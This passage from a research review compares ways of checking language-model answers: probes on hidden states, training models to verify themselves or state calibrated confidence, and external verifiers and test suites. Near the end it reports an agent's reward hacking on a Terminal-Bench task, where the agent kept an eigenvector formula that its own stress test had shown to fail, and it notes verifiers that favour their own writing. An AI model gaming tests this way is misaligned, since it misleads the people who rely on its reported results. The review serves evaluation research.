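The speed advantage should last longer. Gnosis scored an answer in about 25 milliseconds whether the length limit was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, while the Skywork model took 930 milliseconds at the shorter limit and 2,465 at the longer one. A verifier that reads attention maps gives up some speed, however, because the fastest attention software never stores them. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) found that training a verifier on attention and token scores took about 32 GPU-hours, compared with 4 for one trained on hidden states.

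### Scoring each step of the reasoning

Ni and colleagues apply the same idea to single steps of reasoning. One wrong step can spoil the rest of a solution, so a system that samples several possible next steps benefits from a score for each. These scores usually come from a process reward model, a separate language model that reads the reasoning text and rates every step. ReProbe replaces this model with a module of fewer than 10 million parameters on top of the frozen base model.

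For each token in a step, ReProbe takes either the hidden states from all layers or both the attention to the five preceding tokens and the logits of the most likely next tokens. A linear layer reduces these numbers to a vector of length 512, and one transformer layer then combines information across the step's tokens. ReProbe averages the result over the tokens, and a two-layer classifier turns the average into a probability that the step is right. A step is a sentence when the base model is in thinking mode, and otherwise a line, because the prompt makes the model write one step per line.

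Labels are harder to get for steps than for answers, because there is no reference to check each step against. Ni and colleagues sampled three solutions to each of 10,800 maths problems and had a language model mark the steps. This judge received the problem, the reference answer and the full solution, wrote an assessment, and then converted it into a list of ones and zeros. In one version the judge was DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. In the other, the base model marked its own steps. The paper gives the cost of the DeepSeek labels as $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another.

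DeepSeek-R1's labels agreed with human marks on 95% of 17,067 steps from an existing maths dataset and on 87% of steps from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate proofs. The ProofNet figure is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek-R1 marked only 18% of Qwen3-8B's steps there as wrong, so there were nearly as many disagreements as errors. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled most of the tests, which might favour a probe trained on its labels, but the self-labelled version did slightly better, with an overall PR-AUC of 0.604 against 0.582.

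The next table shows PR-AUC for detecting wrong steps, with the best process reward model in each column for comparison. The process reward models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The other tasks were planning problems and general-knowledge questions, and ReProbe was not trained on either.

| Base model | Maths: ReProbe / best rival | Other tasks: ReProbe / best rival | Overall: ReProbe / best rival |
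|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 / 0.514 | 0.667 / 0.595 | 0.604 / 0.565 |
| Phi-4 | 0.300 / 0.373 | 0.538 / 0.535 | 0.448 / 0.474 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 0.403 / 0.371 | 0.474 / 0.467 | 0.447 / 0.427 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.631 / 0.748 | 0.558 / 0.532 | 0.585 / 0.613 |

Ni and colleagues describe ReProbe as matching or exceeding much larger rivals. Their results support this for Qwen3-8B, the model they studied most. ReProbe leads outside maths on all four models, sometimes barely, but the best reward model leads overall on two of them. On grade-school maths with Qwen3-32B, ReProbe scores 0.535 against 0.930 for the reward model. Differences in training may partly explain these results. The Phi-4 version used labels from Qwen3-8B, and the thinking-mode versions had a third as many traces.

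The scores help to pick one of several attempts, and related hidden-state verifiers such as HSRM, LiLaVe and CLUE have the same purpose. With up to ten attempts per problem from Qwen3-8B, average accuracy rose from 59.8% for a single attempt to 62.8% with the best version of ReProbe and 61.5% with the best reward model. A perfect selector would have reached 72.1%. For Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, ReProbe reached 60.6%, the same as plain sequence probability, which requires no training.

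Artem Shelmanov, who helped lead the project, explains in MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026) why a probe trained on maths should work on trip planning: "confidence is something that is more or less universal across domains". The results outside maths are consistent with this explanation. It also implies that the probe will tend to approve a wrong step if the base model shows no sign of uncertainty about it.

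A reward model has its own knowledge and may catch some of those steps. When Ni and colleagues combined the two scores, PR-AUC on MATH rose to 0.613, from 0.586 for the reward model and 0.529 for the probe. To save compute, they also tried having ReProbe score every step and pass only the doubtful ones to the reward model. On MATH, this skipped about 56% of the reward model's evaluations and matched its accuracy.

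## The second view: train the model and its verifier together

A probe on a frozen model can find only what the model already computes. Pre-training rewards predicting text, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards final answers that pass an automatic check. Neither rewards the model for recognising that an answer it has written is wrong. Supporters of joint training therefore see verification as a separate skill that has to be trained. If they are right, joint training can produce a model that verifies answers better than any probe on a frozen model could, and it might also improve the answers themselves.

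Models that haven't been trained to report their confidence do it poorly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two linear probes on the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one predicting its accuracy and the other its stated confidence. At every layer, the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is weaker evidence that accuracy and stated confidence are unrelated than it looks, because vectors with thousands of entries can be almost perpendicular and still give correlated outputs.

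A model may state its confidence poorly even though its hidden states contain information about whether its answer is correct. Training then only has to connect that information to the stated confidence. If the hidden states lack the information, training has to create it, and a probe on the frozen model would detect little. Few joint-training experiments distinguish between these explanations, though how much the second view adds to the first depends on which is correct.

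### Early designs

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on grade-school maths, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution by its final answer. They then trained a second copy of the network to predict the mark at every token of a solution. Its loss had two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

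The second term in the verifier's loss is the usual language-modelling loss, and adding it improved verification. The score came from the logit of one reserved token, so the rest of the vocabulary could still be used to predict text. At test time, a generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one with the highest score. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Although the verifier was trained on both objectives, a separate copy of the network still wrote the solutions.

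Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True), also trained an extra output head to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They trained the whole model along with the head. They sampled 30 answers to each question and labelled each one positive if it was right and negative if it was wrong, so a question with 20 right answers pushed the prediction towards two thirds. On new kinds of task, the head still partly separated easy questions from hard ones, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Because its input contains no answer, the head can't be used to choose between answers to the same question.

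Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, used the same graded answers to train both a probe (a small network on frozen hidden states) and LoRA adapters, which adjust the computation inside the layers. The adapters worked better, and about a thousand graded answers were enough to beat methods without training. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that good confidence estimates require training through the model's features. However, their probe read only the last layer, and Sharma and colleagues later found the strongest signal somewhat past the middle, so part of the adapters' advantage may come from which layer the probe read.

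*Do Language Models know what they know?*, a post on the Nous Research forum, describes similar adapter training on a phi4 model with about 20,000 examples. Its preliminary results were not substantially better than the baselines.

### Rewarding verdicts along with answers

These designs train on a fixed set of graded answers. RLVR produces a fresh supply at every step, because the checker marks each answer as the model writes it. The usual algorithm is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

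$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, add a second kind of prompt to this process. It contains a problem and one of the model's own solutions, and the model must reason about the solution before writing "Yes" or "No". The model earns a reward if its verdict matches the checker's mark. A buffer keeps only solutions from the most recent training steps, because older ones soon stop resembling what the current model writes.

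The labels also become mostly "Yes" once the model solves most problems, so a verifier can earn nearly the full reward by always writing "Yes". Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore scale the reward by difficulty. If $G_c$ of the $G$ solutions to a problem are right and $G_i$ are wrong, accepting a right solution earns $2G_i/G$ and rejecting a wrong one earns $2G_c/G$. With six right solutions and two wrong ones, each correct "Yes" earns 0.5 and each correct "No" earns 1.5. Always giving the same answer, whether "Yes" or "No", then earns 0.375 on average, while a perfect verifier earns 0.75.

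The scaling may have less effect than this suggests. GRPO compares several verdicts on the same solution, and every correct verdict on that solution earns the same reward, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. If the code follows the published formulas, the scaling only removes solutions to problems that the model always solves or never solves.

Measured by accuracy, the models verify their own answers little or no better than a trivial verifier that accepts or rejects everything. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly judged 87.2% of its solutions to the MATH500 problems, up from 73.2% before training. But 83.6% of the trained model's solutions were right, so accepting everything would have been about 83.6% accurate. On the AIME 2024 competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 56.7% verification accuracy. Its answers were right 43% of the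 time, so rejecting everything would have scored about 57%. The model still showed some skill at identifying right answers, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 68, against about 60 for accepting everything.

Answering improved as well. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five maths tests rose from 43.0% with answer training alone to 43.8% with both objectives, and the smaller reasoning model's rose from 52.9% to 56.6%. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) also reports that a similar method improved both skills in Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On hard maths tests, verification accuracy was up to 2.8 times that of models trained only to answer.

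### How LaSeR reads a verdict from one token

Writing a separate verdict for every solution roughly doubles how much the model generates. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the written verdict with the probability of a single token at the end of the answer.

Their derivation starts from verification as a reinforcement-learning problem. After a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the model outputs one verdict token $z$, which can be $z_c$ for "correct" or $z_i$ for "incorrect". The reward $\hat r$ is 1 if the verdict matches the checker's mark and 0 otherwise. The objective is

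$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y,z)\big] - \beta_v\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\beta_v$ sets how large the penalty is for moving.

This kind of objective has a well-known exact solution. The best policy multiplies each token's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then divides by a normalising term $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one:

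$$\pi^*(z \mid x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y)\, e^{\hat r/\beta_v}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{z'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z' \mid x,y)\, e^{\hat r(x,y,z')/\beta_v}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

$$\hat r(x,y,z) = \beta_v \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y)} + \beta_v \log Z$$

For any given answer, only one token earns a reward. If its probability under the frozen copy is $p$, then

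$$Z = 1 + p\,\big(e^{1/\beta_v} - 1\big)$$

When $p\,e^{1/\beta_v}$ is far below 1, $Z$ is close to 1, $\log Z$ is close to 0, and the last term drops out. The reward for the verdict "correct" is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so it equals the checker's mark $r_v$. An ideally trained model would therefore satisfy

$$r_v(x,y) \approx \beta_v \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_c \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_c \mid x,y)} = r_s$$

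Yang and colleagues call $r_s$ the last-token self-rewarding score. Computing $r_v$ requires a reference answer, whereas $r_s$ needs only the model's own probabilities. LaSeR skips the reinforcement learning of verdicts and simply trains $r_s$ to match $r_v$, by adding a squared error to the usual RLVR loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RLVR}} + \alpha\,\big(r_s - r_v\big)^2$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta_v$ are 0.1 in the main experiments.

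### When the approximation holds

With $\beta_v = 0.1$, the factor $e^{1/\beta_v}$ is about 22,000, so the approximation holds only if $p$ is very small. Yang and colleagues found that common words such as "Yes" had a probability below $e^{-9}$, or about 1 in 8,100, after the end of an answer. If $p$ were $e^{-9}$, $p\,e^{1/\beta_v}$ would be about 2.7 and the approximation would fail. The squared error's target score of 1 would also be impossible to reach, because it would require "Yes" to have a probability of 2.7. The highest possible score would be 0.9.

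Using a token that never appears in ordinary text avoids this. Vocabularies contain reserved tokens of this kind, and for the Qwen models Yang and colleagues chose one meant to mark the start of an image. Its probability under the frozen copy was about $e^{-23}$. The product is then $e^{-13}$, so $Z$ differs from 1 by about two parts in a million.

The 2025 derivation's formula for $Z$ mistakenly treated both verdict tokens as earning a reward for the same answer. Yang and colleagues corrected this in the version published in 2026 and added that the approximation depends on a suitable $\beta_v$. The error made no practical difference for a token with a probability as low as $e^{-23}$.

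A small $\beta_v$ causes problems even with a reserved token. At $\beta_v = 0.05$, a score of 1 requires the model to give a meaningless token a probability of $e^{-3}$, about 5%, after every right answer. This interfered with learning to answer. Cross-entropy training, which pushes the verdict token's probability towards 1, also interfered substantially.

The reserved token's log-probability under the frozen copy also barely varies between questions, so a constant $c_{\text{ref}}$ can replace it. The score then needs only the trained model:

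$$r_s = \beta_v\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(z_c \mid x,y) - c_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Suppose the trained Qwen model gives the reserved token a log-probability of −15.5 after an answer. With $c_{\text{ref}} = -23$, the score is 0.1 × (−15.5 + 23) = 0.75, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the verdict is "correct". A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 440,000 and a score of 0 to about 1 in 10 billion, so probabilities in this range hardly affect the text.

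This range can still cause problems. Yang and colleagues considered saving the one extra token by reading the score where the model writes its end marker. With this approach, the model occasionally wrote the reserved token instead of ending the answer and kept writing, which made training less stable.

A squared error against a label of 0 or 1 is smallest when the score equals the chance that the answer is right. LaSeR weights this error so that right and wrong answers count equally overall, which keeps $r_s$ from being a calibrated probability, just as it distorts a probe's scores. The weighting suits a cut-off of 0.5, but using the score as a probability requires recalibrating it.

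### What LaSeR achieved

The next table gives averages over maths tests. "RLVR only" means the model was trained with GRPO to produce answers, then prompted to judge its own solutions. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones, so a coin toss scores 50 and accepting every answer scores 0.

| Starting model | Answers right, %: RLVR only / LaSeR | Verification F1: RLVR only / LaSeR | F1 of a 72B reward model on LaSeR's answers |
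|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8 / 32.8 | 51.0 / 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 / 42.7 | 49.2 / 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0 / 45.5 | 38.8 / 77.6 | 76.8 |

After ordinary RLVR, the models judged their own answers at or below chance. Training with a squared-error loss on one token raised the two larger models' verification scores to nearly 80, about the same as a separate reward model ten times their size. This is the best evidence that training greatly improves self-verification. However, the main comparisons are with prompted verdicts and external reward models, so they don't establish that the information was missing beforehand. A probe on the RLVR-only model would have shown how much of the improvement could have come from information already in its hidden states.

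LaSeR improves answers only slightly, and part of the gain comes from mixing the model's own scores into the reward for answering, with a weight of 10%. Without this step, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41.1% of problems correctly, slightly fewer than with RLVR alone, while the other two models kept most of their gains. On general reasoning questions outside maths, verification F1 during training reached only 65 to 70. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model was weaker at these questions and that the small automatic checker supplied noisy labels.

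### Training only the verifier

If verification is a separate skill, training it might also improve a model's answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* by training Qwen2.5 chat models to judge their own solutions, with no reward for solving problems.

At each step, the current model writes eight solutions to each problem in a batch, and a checker marks them right or wrong. The program discards malformed and overlong solutions, solutions without a single final answer, and every problem that the model never solved. It then draws equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the rest, covering many different problems. Without this balance, a verifier could do well by repeating the more common verdict, because most solutions are wrong early in training and most are right later. The model then judges the selected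 solutions and earns a reward for each correct verdict, again through GRPO.

The comparison group trained for the same 1,000 steps on answering alone. Chen and colleagues also tested two ways of combining the objectives. One mixes them within each step, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues do, and the other alternates between blocks of answer and verification training. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests and, where they report it, average response length in tokens.

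| Model | Answering only | Verifying only | Mixed | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% (1,604) | 21.7% (1,227) | 21.1% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% (3,273) | 29.5% (1,936) | 28.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% (4,458) | 38.4% (1,152) | 37.2% | 40.3% |

Models trained only to verify answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and the largest verification-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to better error detection, which would let a model skip unnecessary re-checking. To test this, they gave models partial solutions containing planted mistakes. The verification-trained model recovered from these mistakes more often than either the original model or the answer-trained one.

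But the table leaves out the models' scores before training, so it can't show how much either kind of training helped. The Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores of 55.2%, 65.9% and 75.5% for the three released models on MATH, the larger test from which MATH500 comes. After verification training, the models scored 54.6%, 65.6% and 74.7% on MATH500. After answer training, they scored 53.7%, 59.6% and 70.9%. The prompts and sampling settings differ, but the scores suggest that verification training left the models' math ability roughly unchanged, while answer training lowered it. If answer training did make the models worse, verification training could match it without improving them.

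Accuracy results on harder tests are mixed. The verification-trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 18.1% from answer training, but it did better on AIME 2024, with 19.4% compared with 16.3%. Each competition has only 30 problems. The alternating schedule has the best average for two of the three models, but it requires extra computation to generate and judge solutions.

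The evidence for better verification is firmer. Chen and colleagues asked the models to judge solutions written by another model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Verification training raised the smallest model's accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while answer training left it at 46.0%. This supports the claim that learning to answer does not teach a small model to verify. For the largest model, however, answer training raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, close to the 69.5% from verification training. Answer training may therefore improve verification more as models grow, although three sizes up to 7 billion parameters are too few to establish a trend.

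### Checking a fact before answering

Factual questions need a different design because a model can't check a date by recalculating it, as it can with a sum. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriFY, which teaches a model to question itself and to decline to answer when its replies conflict.

A training example might begin with the question about Australia's capital and the base model's first answer, "Sydney". A larger model then writes a related question, such as which city houses the federal parliament. The base model answers this without seeing its first answer, perhaps with "Canberra". It then answers the original question again, this time seeing the related question and its answer. A judge model checks whether the first and second answers to the original question agree. If they agree, the example ends with the answer, and if they conflict, it ends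 with a refusal. Fine-tuning on many such examples teaches the base model to produce the whole sequence by itself.

These examples contain false statements, and ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to repeat them. VeriFY therefore leaves the false stages out of the loss. In its lighter version, with $H_j = 1$ for a stage $s_j$ that contains a false answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j:\,H_j = 0}\;\sum_{t \in s_j} \log p_\theta(t \mid \text{everything before } t)$$

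The word "Sydney" stays in the context, so the model learns how to respond to it, but no update makes "Sydney" more likely. A stricter version removes every stage up to the last false one.

On trivia questions, the stricter version cut Gemma-2-9B's share of wrong answers from 22.0% to 10.0%, while right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.7%. Training the model to refuse questions it had previously got wrong reduced wrong answers to 6.9%, but right answers fell to 64.3%.

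Altinisik and colleagues summarise the trade-off with an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of attempted answers that are right, and recall, the share of the original model's right answers that remain after training. They don't report the score for the original models, but it can be calculated because an original model's recall is 100% by definition. With VeriFY, Gemma-2-9B's score rises from 87.5 to 91.2, while Llama-3.1-8B's falls slightly, from 91.5 to 91.0. A user who minds wrong answers more than refusals might still prefer the trained Llama, which gave 9.7% wrong answers instead of 14.8%.

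The choice of training examples limits what VeriFY can learn. Altinisik and colleagues keep an example only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second conflicted with it. They discard every case in which the first answer was wrong and the second agreed with it. The fine-tuned model therefore never practises refusing when a consistency check misses the error.

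### Why a Brier reward favours honest probabilities

Verdicts and refusals are yes-or-no decisions, but many users want a probability. RLVR gives no incentive to state one accurately, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a method called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward subtracts a Brier term from the usual mark $y$:

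$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so stating the true probability earns the most on average. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40 and hedging at 0.5 earns 0.45. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property "proper". A penalty equal to the absolute difference between $q$ and $y$ would not be proper, because claiming certainty would then earn the most for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

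The reward must also preserve the incentive to answer well. With honest confidence, the expected reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model never gains by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right. Some proper scoring rules don't preserve this incentive. Suppose the reward instead added the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.

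Damani and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration without reducing accuracy, on the kinds of questions used in training and on other kinds. It also outperformed separate classifiers trained afterwards to assign confidence. This result supports the second view more directly than a comparison with untrained confidence would.

The same principle works without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities of the tokens that state the confidence, and needs only right-or-wrong labels. It reduced calibration error by up to 54.7% compared with the best baseline.

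Other methods first estimate a target confidence and then train the model to state it. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) uses the share of the model's own sampled answers that were right, so every answer to a question gets the same target, right or wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested such targets on sets containing one right and one wrong answer to each question, where the targets had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. After training on them, the model's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.73 on eight maths tests, presumably because the model had learned to tell easy questions from hard ones.

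### Teaching a model to state its probe's score

One method combines the frozen-model and joint-training views by using a probe's scores as training targets. Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, trains a linear probe on a model's hidden states to score each answer, then fine-tunes adapters so that the model outputs that score as its stated confidence. After training, getting the confidence score requires neither the probe nor access to the hidden states.

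The experiments covered eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On seven of them, the probes had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88, while the average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%. After training, models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to rank answers. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap. Cacioli also found that swapping hidden states at the position where the model states its confidence changed that confidence, but swapping them in the middle of the question did not. These results favour the explanation that the model already has the information and training connects it to the stated confidence.

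Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, reached a similar result with reasoning models. They used 10,000 trivia questions to train a linear probe on the hidden state just before the final answer. They then had the model write new traces and replaced every confidence figure with the probe's score. In one trace, the model named York as the first European City of Culture in Britain, with a confidence of 85. The right answer was Glasgow, and they replaced the 85 with the probe's score of 66. A separate model removed traces whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining traces.

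For Qwen3-14B, calibration error on three sets of factual questions outside the training data fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Rescaling the original stated confidence with a curve fitted on trivia questions reduced the error only to 0.274. Fine-tuning on the same traces with the original confidence figures reduced it only to 0.522, so the improvement came from the new confidence figures, not the extra training.

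The choice of teacher mattered too. Xi and colleagues trained another copy to state the model's accuracy on each question, measured over many samples. These labels were more accurate than the probe's scores on the training questions, but they led to a calibration error of 0.227 on new questions, twice as high as with the probe's scores. Their explanation is that the probe's score depends only on the model's hidden state, so the model can learn to reproduce it for new questions. Measured accuracy also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't reflect, and the model can only memorise that variation.

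The probe's score mostly reflects the model's learned estimate of how likely it is to get a question right, and does little to distinguish its correct answers to that question from its incorrect ones. When Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-8B. Replacing each answer's score with the average for its question further reduced calibration error, to 0.099 for Qwen.

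Training may capture information that the probe missed. Xi and colleagues also applied ConfTuner, which learns from right-or-wrong labels without a probe, to the same Qwen model. On factual questions outside the training data, its AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.783 from the probe's scores, although its calibration error was slightly worse at 0.125. These results come from a single run. ConfTuner also trains only the final confidence figure. Among responses that also gave a confidence during the reasoning, the two figures differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases.

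## The third view: judge the answer from outside the model

Probes and joint training both judge an answer using the weights that produced it. Supporters of external verifiers argue that whatever caused a mistake can also keep the model from detecting it. For example, a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably answer "Sydney", give that word a high probability, and output "True" when asked to check it. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, describe a related problem in which the verifier's scores rise while accuracy stays flat as a model repeatedly checks and revises its own work.

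The objection to this view is that training a verifier on correctness labels differs from asking a model for a verdict without that training. LaSeR, for example, raised self-verification from about chance to the level of a reward model ten times as large. An external verifier may also repeat the base model's mistakes, since large models learn from much of the same text.

External verifiers can also use knowledge or computation that the base model lacked. A larger model may know the capital of Australia, and a program can run code that the base model has only written. Using a better model as a verifier is more useful when problems are easier to check than to solve, or when the model is affordable for reading answers but too expensive for writing all of them. It is less useful for trivia, where the better model could simply be asked the question, since judging "Canberra" takes the same knowledge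 as answering.

The practical argument for a text judge is that it works on models whose weights and internal signals are closed. But the company running the model has access to both, so it could attach a probe and publish its score. A text judge may also lack information it needs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* that the record of an agent's run (the commands the model issued and the replies it got) may not show the final state of the files it changed. A judge that reads only the record has to rely on what the agent happened to look at.

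### Reward models and verifiers that reason

An outcome reward model is a language model that reads a question and a complete answer and outputs one number. Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifier was an early example, trained on right-or-wrong labels. Many later reward models learn from pairs of answers that people have ranked, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(q, y^{+}) - r(q, y^{-})\big)$$

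where $r$ is the model's score, $y^{+}$ is the preferred answer and $y^{-}$ is the other one. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. This helps to explain why the reward model compared with Gnosis could rank trivia answers well while its raw scores made very poor probabilities.

Ranking whole solutions with a process reward model requires combining its step scores, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Steps scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.34 by multiplication and 0.4 by the minimum. Multiplication penalises long solutions, while the minimum depends only on the worst step.

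Other verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They can redo a calculation or try a counterexample, which a single pass through a reward model leaves little room for. If the verifier samples $K$ pieces of reasoning $c_1, \dots, c_K$ about an answer $y$, its score can be the average probability of a positive verdict:

$$s = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{"Yes"} \mid q, y, c_k)$$

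Generating each verdict may then take as much computation as generating the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses a verifier of this type for written proofs, which have no final number to compare with a reference. The verifier grades each proof against a rubric, and a second verifier checks the first one's assessment. These grades served as the reward for training the proof-writing model, which reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

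Verifiers can also compare answers in pairs, which *V1* (2026) found improved the accuracy of the selected answer by up to 10% over scoring each one alone. But like any judge that reads only text, these verifiers can respond to features other than correctness. The known problems that Sun and colleagues list include sensitivity to presentation, sensitivity to the order of the answers, and a preference for the judge's own writing.

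### Exact checkers

An exact checker is a program that applies fixed rules. A Sudoku checker confirms that every row, column and box contains each digit once. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every line of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier lines. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Sudoku and proof checkers don't need a reference answer, but the programs that mark maths answers during training do, so they can't mark answers to new problems.

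When an external checker covers everything the user asked for and takes little compute, a learned confidence score isn't needed to judge the answer. A completed Sudoku grid that passes the check is correct even if a probe gives it a low score. A score can still save time before the check if it is used to stop a failing attempt early or to choose which of 100 attempts to test first. A proof checker, however, doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the question the user had in mind.

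Unit tests leave much more unchecked because they cover only some inputs. Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks for agents, graded by automatic tests. Its maintainers fixed 19 tasks for version 4.0 after users' reports and their own runs revealed faults in instructions, environments and verifiers.

Sun and colleagues found a faulty solution that had passed one of the benchmark's tests. The task was to write a function that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix, and its eigenvector, faster than a standard library does. For a 2 × 2 matrix with $a$ and $b$ in its top row, the submitted code used

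$$v = (b,\; \lambda - a)$$

This formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but if the entries differ hugely in size, the computed eigenvalue $\lambda$ can round to exactly $a$, which makes the second component zero and the answer wrong. The benchmark missed this because both of its correctness tests reset the random seed, so they tried the same matrix for each size. Its speed test generated 100 more matrices per size but never checked the results. Sun and colleagues' system, Agent-as-a-Verifier, found a failing matrix by running the code on 4,083 arrays.

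They call the solution reward hacking, meaning it exploited the test instead of doing the task. The label seems a little strong for a rounding error on a matrix with entries around $10^{23}$. But the agent's own stress test had shown a failure of this kind, and the final code kept the faulty formula.

### Same model, same family or different family

If a model's blind spots carry over to its verdicts, a different model should be better at catching its errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, maths and general knowledge. Models judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family (such as Qwen3), and those of models from other families. They reasoned in text before each verdict.

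Lu and colleagues measured the benefit with a quantity called verifier gain. Suppose that the base model keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. In the long run, the accuracy of the accepted answers equals the verifier's precision, so

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \text{base model's accuracy}$$

They checked this formula on 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and it predicted the actual improvements well.

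Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, the strongest tested, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Among models judging their own answers, those that solved more problems also accepted a larger share of their wrong answers. When models judged another model's answers, they accepted more wrong ones if the two models' solutions were more alike. Lu and colleagues conclude that verifiers favour solutions resembling their own, and recommend choosing a verifier unlike the base model.

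But some of this pattern would appear without any bias. Take a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, no matter which model wrote them. If the base model is right 60% of the time, precision is 82%, a gain of 22 points. If it is right 90% of the time, precision is 96%, a gain of only 6 points. A strong model judging itself is judging a strong base model, whereas its average over other families includes many weak ones. Lu and colleagues average the results this way, so their self-verification gains would be lower for strong models even if the verifiers were impartial.

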